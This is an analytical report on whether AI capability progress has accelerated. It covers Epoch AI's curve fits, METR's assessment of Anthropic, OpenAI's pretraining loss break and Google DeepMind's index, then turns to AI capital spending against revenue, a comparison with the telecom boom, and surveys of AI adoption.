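Epoch AI judged the curves by expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff, initially June 2024 for the ECI, and used it to predict later scores. It then added one observation and repeated the process. It measured each curve's typical error over several forecast lengths, and had decided beforehand to treat six months as the main one.

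Epoch AI then dropped observations one at a time or, for the daily series, one continuous tenth of the data at a time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials was included in the set of best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

From 2023 onward, there was strong evidence that the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had all accelerated rather than followed a single straight line. Across the three, fitting separate trends to models with and without reasoning training gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

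Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the study can't establish a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters for long-range forecasts because the reasoning split implies steady progress at a faster pace, while the hyperbolic curve implies that progress will keep accelerating towards infinity. Epoch AI also chose its curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had arrived, which makes the reasoning split look better in the validation than it would have in a forecast made in early 2024.

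Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted them best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could easily go undetected.

The three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Laboratories have also deliberately targeted these subjects. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. So a forecaster can't assume that a doubling on these measures means a doubling in legal advice or management.

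### Whether compute can explain the 2024 acceleration

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the speed-up in the ECI to April 2024. It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterwards, although scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

A simple calculation shows how much extra compute such a change would take. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute always adds the same number of points. If compute has been growing by a factor g each year, making capability grow s times as fast requires compute to grow by a factor of

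g^s

each year. For the ECI, s is 15 ÷ 8, or about 1.9. With g equal to 5, training compute would have had to start growing about 20-fold a year. Nothing of the kind happened. Epoch AI's figure for the largest runs is 5 times a year for the whole period since 2020.

Total training compute therefore can't explain the 2024 acceleration, but changes in how developers used compute still might. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months of each other, developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, models began to produce long chains of reasoning, and developers let models use more compute when answering. Separate series for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference could show which of these changes mattered most, because a single total doesn't show compute moving from one use to another.

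### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's apparent speed-up came later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical error in one analysis, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

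When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference, either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

A company's trend can also differ from the industry's because the leading company changes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, the AI commentator nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. Suppose one laboratory's progress goes from 7 to 14 points a year in 2024, and another's goes from 8 to 16 points a year in 2025. When the second takes the lead, the industry's record starts rising by 16 points a year instead of 14, a speed-up of only 14 percent, even though the second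 laboratory doubled its pace.

Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break may be the gain from large-scale reasoning training, which came later than at OpenAI. METR instead guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. With a total speed-up of 1.9, METR's guess implies that without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. A late gain from reasoning training should leave Anthropic on a new straight line, while help from steadily better AI should keep bending the line upwards.

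The choice of models affects this estimate too. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted METR's data using only Anthropic's largest model family at each date, first Opus and then Mythos. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the data quite well. A jump raises the level only once, so a forecaster who mistakes part of it for a steeper slope will predict too much progress in every later year.

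#### Training compute and R&D compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is plausible given how much faster compute would have had to grow. If Anthropic's training compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to start growing about 14-fold a year to explain a 1.9-fold speed-up. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations also supports this conclusion, but doesn't prove it, because the largest models, which set the records, probably used more.

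R&D compute is harder to rule out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. The argument uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If research labour, counting both people and AI, doubles while compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by 46 percent. If compute doubles too, the pace of progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. Compute plays a larger role in the Whitfill model, where doubling the pace would require R&D compute to grow, say, 16-fold a year instead of 4-fold.

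Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI made its researchers more productive, AI is indirectly responsible for the effect of those chips. A regulator would still want to separate that effect from AI's direct effect on researchers' productivity, because a limit on R&D compute could remove only the effect of the chips.

#### The missing evidence

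Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion. METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

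According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, so METR did not verify that division.

The public part of the assessment gives stronger evidence of a speed-up on well-specified tasks than of any particular cause. METR's judgement carries weight because it had access to far more data than other outsiders, but the 80 percent figure is still a guess. The question already matters in practice because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

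### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company put down to more compute and organisational investment.

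Extra compute could plausibly explain a single model that scores above the trend. Ho and colleagues' estimate from the Llama families implies that tripling training compute adds a little over 4 ECI points, so a model with three times the expected compute would score about 4 points above the trend line. If compute then grew at its usual rate, later models would stay above the old line but improve no faster than before. By the same rough estimate, Claude Mythos Preview's 5.8-point lead over Anthropic's earlier trend would require about four times the expected compute.

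Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis in an interview on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This can be reconciled with the October report, since AI may have become more useful after that report or may have helped to sustain a steady pace, but neither statement includes a measured speed-up.

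More frequent releases are not in themselves a speed-up in capability. If a laboratory goes from two releases a year to six while its models still gain 12 points a year, the average gain per release falls from 6 points to 2.

Google DeepMind's steady index doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, because the laboratories use AI differently and measure progress on different scales. But the index is evidence against the idea that AI-written code automatically speeds up progress. Writing code may not have been the main limit on Google DeepMind's research, and people still had to take part in most of the changes.

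### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest break is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected lines to Pachocki's series, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

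The ratio of seven is less certain than the break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, reports that METR now gives a range of 4 to 10, depending on how the trend is fitted. The ratio is unstable because the earlier slope is so close to zero. Much of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two years later o3's loss was hardly lower than GPT-4's.

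From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the newest models, loss fell by roughly 0.2 in four years, or 0.05 a year. The recent rate is about three times that average. If OpenAI was catching up after the flat years just before the break, the long-run average is a fairer baseline than those years.

According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own Capability Index (MCI), which combines results from several tests, has a matching break. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the ECI rose by 8.8 points. If the same ratio held in 2026, a fall in loss of 0.156 would add about 49 points a year, compared with the ECI's usual 14. A ratio based on two models is crude, but a moderate error in it couldn't explain a difference this large.

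The indices could still have missed a smaller acceleration. At 14 points a year, capability rises 10.5 points in nine months. Doubling that pace would add another 10.5 points, which should be visible, but a 30 percent speed-up would add only about 3, similar to the uncertainty in a single model's score. Larger changes would also be harder to detect on benchmarks where scores are already near the maximum.

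### Why the loss fell faster

AI-assisted research is one possible cause, since AI could lower loss by helping researchers write code, run experiments and find better training methods. It is a more plausible cause of the continuing fall during 2026 than of the start of that fall. A model released around February 2026 must have started training months earlier and used research from before that, when AI systems were less capable. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between a model's release and its effects on later models.

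A backlog of improvements could explain the start of the speed-up. *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (gw, 2026), calls this the null hypothesis. For about two years, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied all the waiting improvements at once and then trained successively larger models. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left enough time for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months.

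This account fits the flat years as well as the break. It also fits Anthropic's loss curve, which kept falling before 2026 and sped up less clearly afterwards. If AI assistance were the main cause at both companies, we would expect a clearer break at Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration in capability. But the companies measure loss on different data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

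More compute is part of the backlog account, but it could also explain the fall in loss by itself. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its pretraining loss barely moved. The company was evidently using most of the new chips for other work, such as reinforcement learning and serving customers. Moving even some of that capacity to pretraining could have allowed a large one-off increase in the size of its runs. Pachocki's loss series doesn't include the compute behind each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from extra compute.

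The break could also be partly a measurement artefact. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. thezvi doubts that an artefact explains the curve's shape. The suspected tokenizer problem dates from GPT-4o in 2024, so it couldn't have caused a break in 2026. But it could have hidden some earlier progress, because longer tokens raise the average loss. In that case, the true decline before 2026 was steeper than 0.022 a year, and the acceleration was smaller than it looks.

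### Why the capability indices did not follow

METR researchers proposed an answer to this separate question on 5 December 2026. They suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text a model produces while working through a problem. A model that uses them better can score higher even if its pretraining loss hardly changes. The ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so both indices reflect this skill, but pretraining loss does not.

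Suppose OpenAI's models gain 14 points a year on a capability index, before and after the start of 2026. Before 2026, better pretrained models might have contributed 2 of those points and better use of output tokens 12. If the contributions then changed to 9 and 5, pretraining loss would suddenly start falling much faster, while the index kept rising at the same rate.

The weakness of this hypothesis is that the two changes would have to nearly cancel out. That would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI had moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, since progress in reinforcement learning would then slow as progress in pretraining sped up. As Techkoll notes, METR published the idea as a preliminary research note, with less review than its full reports. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the loss fell, so it could be true alongside any of the other explanations.

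### Data that would separate the explanations

Several of these causes could have acted at the same time, so the aim is to estimate how much each contributed. The table gives a test for each.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Loss at a fixed amount of compute falls faster as AI tools improve | Repeated training runs of the same size, with records of AI use |
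| Delayed improvements | Many older ideas enter training at once, then progress slows | Dates when researchers found and first used each improvement |
| More compute | Larger runs account for the fall, with little change at a fixed size | Pretraining compute for every model in the series |
| Measurement artefact | The break shrinks or disappears on other text | Loss per character on several larger datasets |
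| Better use of output tokens before 2026 | Scores with a strict token limit speed up in 2026 | Benchmark results for the same models at several token limits |

The most useful disclosure for testing whether capability still follows compute would be each model's pretraining compute. Analysts could then plot loss against compute instead of time. If the models from before and after February 2026 lay on one smooth curve, larger runs would explain the break. If the newer models had much lower loss at the same compute, OpenAI's algorithms or data must have improved.

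That result wouldn't show who or what made the improvements. To find out, a laboratory could record when each idea was proposed, how much AI contributed to it and when it entered a training run. A stronger test would be to give AI tools to randomly chosen research projects and withhold them from others, with the same R&D compute for each project.

Evaluators could test METR's hypothesis about output tokens by running old and new models on the same tasks with limits of, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores at the lowest limit should improve faster in 2026 than before, even though scores without a limit do not. WeirdML could offer a partial check, since it restricts attempts and tools. Progress on it did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived, so an acceleration in 2026 would suggest that better pretrained models were the cause.

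OpenAI can provide some of the evidence without new disclosures about past models, by continuing to publish its loss on the same dataset. If a backlog explains the faster decline in loss, the decline should slow as the backlog runs out, perhaps towards the long-run average of 0.05 a year. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year through 2027, with pretraining compute growing no faster than before, that would be much harder to explain without a lasting improvement in research.

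## Comparing investment with revenue

Companies pay for data centres long before the data centres earn anything, because construction takes time and customers then have to find uses for the models. Investment runs ahead of revenue in almost any fast-growing industry, so a wide gap doesn't show that the spending is a mistake. To judge the gap, a forecaster needs to know how much the assets must eventually earn and how long their owners can wait.

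### What a trillion dollars has to earn

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected total AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. Suppose investors put that sum into assets that last n years, and their cost of capital (the yearly return they require) is r. To get their money back with that return, they need a yearly payment of

payment = investment × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

This is the formula for repaying a loan in equal instalments. For a five-year life and a 10 percent cost of capital, it gives $1 trillion × 0.10 ÷ 0.379, or about $264 billion a year.

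That money has to be left over after running costs such as electricity and staff. If running costs take 40 percent of revenue, customers must pay $440 billion a year. The table gives the yearly payment before running costs, in billions of dollars, under other assumptions.

| Life of the assets | 5% cost of capital | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 367 | 402 | 438 |
| 5 years | 231 | 264 | 298 |
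| 8 years | 155 | 187 | 223 |

The result depends more on the life of the assets than on the cost of capital. A chip may run for eight years, but newer chips can make it uncompetitive sooner. Buildings and power equipment last much longer. If 40 percent of the $1 trillion buys assets that last 20 years and the rest buys chips that last five, the payment at a 10 percent cost of capital falls to about $205 billion.

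These figures each cover a single year's investment. If companies spend $1 trillion every year on five-year assets, they will eventually be paying for five years' worth of assets at once, at $1.32 trillion a year. Payments are lower while capex is growing rapidly, because spending in earlier years was much smaller. If capex has reached $1 trillion after growing 70 percent a year, the payments on all five years' assets come to about $600 billion a year. Even if capex then stays flat, the payments more than double over the next four years.

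Delays also raise the required annual payment. If the original trillion dollars of assets earns nothing in the first year, the payment in each of the remaining four years rises from $264 billion to $347 billion. If the assets earn nothing for two years, it rises to $487 billion in each of the remaining three.

Investors would also get their 10 percent if the assets earned $48 billion after running costs in the first year and earnings then doubled every year. But that return would depend on earning $763 billion in the fifth year. If earnings stopped growing after the third year, investors would recover only about half of their trillion in present value. The first three years would look the same in both cases, so you can't tell from low revenue early in a boom whether the investment will pay off.

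### How companies pay for the gap

Large companies can cover the gap with profits from other businesses, but only for a limited time. Epoch AI finds that capex already takes up most of operating profit at the leading cloud companies. With capex growing 70 percent a year and operating cash flow growing 23 percent, a company that spent half of its operating cash flow on capex would spend 69 percent of it after one year, 96 percent after two and 132 percent after three. It would then have to borrow, sell shares or slow its capex growth.

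Borrowing spreads the risk of weak revenue along the supply chain. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the chip designer Broadcom has sought $60 billion in debt to fund chips for Anthropic. Anthropic has about $161 billion in equipment leases tied to Broadcom. As of September, it planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure with six partners over a decade, and was obliged to pay about 80 percent of that. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, its suppliers and their lenders would depend on its ability to keep paying.

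*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had committed a total of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, while the company's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. The commitments therefore make sense only if revenue keeps growing. Yet many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contracts, as Dina notes, so they could leave while most of the commitments remained.

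Selling shares gives a company more time, because shareholders can't demand repayment on a fixed date. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI, which is still private, was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It expected to burn $45 billion in cash this year and reportedly had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that pace the money would last almost three years, so a few weak months wouldn't force OpenAI to stop investing, although they could make raising more money more expensive.

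### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has the best public figures because it had to file a prospectus, called an S-1, before selling shares to the public. Its revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The table combines figures from the filing with figures from investor documents that Fortune (2026) reported. The value for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus the other three quarters.

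| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | | $3 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | about 80% | $6 billion |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.0 billion | about 40% | $8 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 140% | $19 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $46 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $68 billion |

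Revenue growth sped up sharply in early 2026 and slowed in the third quarter. Comparisons with the previous year would not show the slowdown, because third-quarter revenue was still 12 times its level a year earlier. Even the slower pace of 47 percent a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 over a year.

The industry's revenue growth also accelerated, partly because the mix of companies changed. Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Gemini, was growing at an annualised factor of 8 in early 2026, up from 4.7 in 2025. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. If one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 20 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.6-fold in the first year and 5.9-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Anthropic's growth did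 accelerate in early 2026, but faster demand doesn't explain the whole rise in the industry's growth rate.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, almost three times the figure a year earlier. New models, price cuts and a push into AI agents contributed to the increase. But Forlini writes that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's expectations.

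The report, based on anonymous sources, attributed the flat revenue partly to a poor reception for GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model only in mid-November, so it can't explain why revenue was flat in October. Competition is another plausible cause, since Google's newest model was gaining users. If customers moved from OpenAI to Google, total spending on AI could have kept rising. Two months of flat revenue at one company are therefore weak evidence that demand for AI has stalled.

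AI revenue is harder to isolate at the cloud companies. Todd leaves out Gemini because outsiders can't easily separate its revenue from the rest of Google's. A cloud division's total revenue includes ordinary storage and computing as well as the rent that AI developers pay. Counting only OpenAI and Anthropic understates what customers spend on AI, but adding every cloud division's revenue would overstate it by much more.

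### Run rates and double counting

The $50 billion for OpenAI is a run rate, which is revenue over a short period scaled up to a year. Suppose a company earns $1 billion in January, $1.2 billion in February and $1.44 billion in March. Multiplying the quarter's revenue by four gives $14.6 billion, while multiplying March's revenue by twelve gives $17.3 billion. The second figure is 19 percent higher only because it uses a different period, and neither is revenue the company has earned in a year.

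Run rates therefore show a slowdown earlier than quarterly accounts do. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $40 billion a year, but its run rate at the end of September was $50 billion. If the run rate stays at that level through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, 25 percent more than in the third quarter, even though sales will not have grown since the end of September.

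Anthropic's filing can be used to check its earlier run rates. Epoch AI reported that the run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter of 2026. Revenue for that quarter was equivalent to $19 billion a year, about midway between the two. The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to only $68 billion a year, so growth in August and September was probably much slower than in the spring.

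Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud partners differently. In an example from Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow US accounting rules.

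News reports in September put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion, because the company had restated it for investors using Anthropic's method, but it was $50 billion by OpenAI's own method. If the same ratio held for the whole third quarter, OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method would have been about $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink from 70 percent to about 20 percent.

Adding up revenue along the supply chain causes a bigger error. For example, customers might pay $150 to a company that sells a coding assistant. That company pays $100 to an AI developer, which pays $60 to a cloud company, which spends $40 on chips. The four suppliers together report $350 in revenue, but customers have spent only $150. An analyst checking whether demand can support the investment should count only that $150.

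Whether a particular data centre is profitable depends on the rent its owner receives. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If Anthropic's bill stayed at that level for a year, the two companies would spend about $90 billion, enough to support roughly $340 billion of five-year assets at a 10 percent cost of capital, before the owners' running costs. Any assets beyond that have to earn their return from other customers or from uses such as advertising.

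Investors, rather than customers, pay some of that rent. In the third quarter OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of 15 percent of revenue. A dollar from either developer is worth the same to a cloud company, but OpenAI's payments depend more on investors continuing to fund it.

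### Signs of scarcity and overbuilding

If companies were already building too much, the price of renting chips should fall faster than technical progress alone would cause. Todd notes that compute had usually become about 30 percent cheaper each year, but in early 2026 prices rose 30 percent in four months. On the old trend they would have fallen about 11 percent, so they ended up 46 percent higher than expected.

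Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company blamed this spending for most of its swing from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Compute under short contracts cost it "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Compute was evidently still scarce, since Anthropic would hardly have paid this premium if it could have chosen among idle chips.

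Demand for tokens also appears to have outgrown supply. Global capacity to run AI agents was growing about 4.6-fold a year, while frontier companies' revenue was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Unless the average price per token rose by more than about 70 percent a year, token use must have grown faster than capacity. The average price probably rose somewhat, because customers were moving to more expensive models, so this comparison supports the evidence from rental prices but can't replace it.

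Price cuts are harder to interpret. According to Nolan, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without these reductions, revenue would have grown about 51 percent instead of 47 percent. A developer might cut prices because its models have become cheaper to run, because rivals are taking its customers, or because it has spare capacity. Only spare capacity would suggest overbuilding, and it doesn't fit with Anthropic's purchases of expensive compute.

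There is a serious argument that chips will stay scarce. Todd estimates that an H100 rents for around $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could do the work of a remote employee who costs $50 an hour, companies would have reason to pay far more for chips, and even very large investments could pay off. The argument holds only if AI workers become good enough to replace such employees and chip supply doesn't grow so fast that competition drives the rent back down.

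A shortage in 2026 also doesn't show that there will be enough customers for the capacity planned for 2028. When chips are scarce, every developer has a reason to sign long contracts, and each may be counting on the same future customers. Suppose three developers each expect to win half of a market and build enough capacity to serve that half. Together they will have 50 percent more capacity than the market needs, even if it grows exactly as they forecast.

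Better evidence of overbuilding would be idle chips, rents falling faster than the usual 30 percent a year, and developers trying to sublet capacity or renegotiate contracts. Cancelled projects are ambiguous, because power shortages or local objections can stop construction even when demand is strong.

### What share prices measure

Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn over many years. In a simple model, the value of a company whose profits grow at a steady rate g for ever is

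value = next year's profit ÷ (r − g).

With r at 10 percent and g at 7 percent, the company is worth 33 times next year's profit. If investors lower their forecast of growth to 6 percent, it is worth 25 times that profit, and its shares fall by a quarter. A rise in r from 10 to 11 percent has the same effect. Next year's profit does not change in either case.

The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters attributed a sharp fall in tech stocks on 5 November to worries about financing and returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). Investors can have all these worries without thinking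 that AI models have stopped improving.

Anthropic went public during the same slump, in the largest flotation on record. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The shares fell below that price within a week, but by 4 December they traded 45 percent above it. Anthropic published no new quarterly results in those two weeks, so the swing can't have reflected a change in its reported revenue.

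The fall in chip shares and the rise in Anthropic's could have the same cause. If investors came to expect cheaper chips, they would forecast lower profits for chip makers and higher profits for companies that rent chips. An index that combined all AI shares would hide this shift.

A one-day fall in share prices is even harder to interpret. On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12 percent. Forlini links the falls to the report on OpenAI's revenue, but Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a Senate hearing the day before, and we can't tell from the share price alone how much each event contributed.

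Share prices still matter for forecasts of investment, because they affect how much money a company can raise by selling shares. To raise $20 billion this way, a company valued at $1 trillion must sell about 2 percent of itself. At half that valuation, it must sell about 4 percent. A long slump in share prices could therefore reduce capital spending even if customers kept buying more AI.

### The telecom boom of the late 1990s

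Telecommunications companies went through such a collapse in investment a generation ago. After the United States opened its telecom markets to more competition in 1996, they borrowed heavily and sold shares to lay fibre-optic cable. Many relied on a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who collected data from network operators, found that by the late 1990s traffic was only about doubling each year. A company planning two years ahead at the claimed rate would have expected traffic to rise nearly 160-fold, but it rose about fourfold.

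Engineers had meanwhile learned to send many signals through one fibre on different wavelengths of light, so existing cables could carry far more traffic. Prices fell, and companies with large debts couldn't earn enough to repay them. The Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network builders, went bankrupt in 2002. By 2003, US telecom companies were investing roughly half as much as in 2000.

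Internet traffic continued to roughly double each year throughout the collapse. At that rate it grew about eightfold in three years, so investment per unit of traffic fell to about a sixteenth of its earlier level. Anyone who measured internet use by investment or share prices would have wrongly concluded that it was falling.

Spare capacity explains how this was possible. If a network can carry ten times its current traffic and traffic doubles every year, it will take 3.3 years to fill. Its owner can stop building for most of that time without turning anyone away. Investment depends on how much more capacity companies expect to need, so it can collapse even while demand is growing fast, if that growth is slower than they planned for.

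In an AI version of this pattern, chip orders and rents would start to fall while customers kept using more tokens. Developers' revenue might grow slowly or fall, because each token would sell for less. The table compares this with a continuing shortage and a real failure of demand.

| Indicator | Continuing shortage | Telecom-style collapse | Failure of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | Rise | Fall | Fall |
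| Chip rents | Stay above the usual downward trend | Drop well below it | Drop well below it |
| Tokens used | Limited by capacity | Keep growing quickly | Level off or fall |
| Developers' revenue | Rises | Uncertain | Falls |

Token use distinguishes the last two cases. The figure should cover the whole market, because a single developer's token use can fall when its customers switch to a rival.

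Computing capacity could keep growing after such a collapse. Suppose buyers have 975 units of computing power, 625 of which they added in the past year. If spending then halved while performance per dollar improved by a factor of 1.49, they would still add about 466 units over the next year, increasing their capacity by 48 percent. Customers could then process many more tokens, particularly if algorithms also became more efficient.

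The comparison with telecoms is limited because chips lose value much faster than fibre. Fibre laid in 1999 was still useful many years later, so companies that bought it cheaply from bankrupt owners could build new services on it. At recent rates of improvement, a dollar buys 3.3 times as much computing power after three years, so buyers would gain less from a bankrupt company's old chips than from its buildings and power connections.

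The comparison with fibre is also limited because AI developers need compute for experiments and training, whereas web developers didn't need new fibre to invent better websites. A collapse in AI investment could leave plenty of capacity for existing models while slowing the development of better ones. Use might then keep growing for years, as internet traffic did, but forecasters couldn't assume that capability would keep improving at the same pace.

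## Measuring adoption

Researchers measure how widely AI has spread by estimating the adoption rate, the share of people or firms that use it at all in a stated period. Revenue is a poor substitute because a few heavy users can bring in as much money as millions of light ones. Recent estimates of the adoption rate range from a fifth to nearly nine-tenths.

### Why published rates differ

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the national results. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask workers through the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey, and report the results in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Gallup, a polling company, also surveys workers, and Tech Newsday reports its results in *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).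 Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, measures adoption from its customers' payments. Kharazian (2026) gives Ramp's latest figures in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which executives answer, with other surveys. The consultancy McKinsey surveys people in many countries about their organisations, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes an official figure for AI adoption in Europe each year.

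| Survey or index | Period | Sample | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | About 20,000 US employers | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25% of firms |
| Eurostat | 2025 | EU firms with at least ten employees | Any of a list of AI technologies | 20% of firms |
| Ramp AI Index | October 2026 | More than 85,000 US businesses that use Ramp | Any payment for AI that month | 57% of these businesses |
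| Real-Time Population Survey | May 2026 | About 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI "for your job" | 45% of workers |
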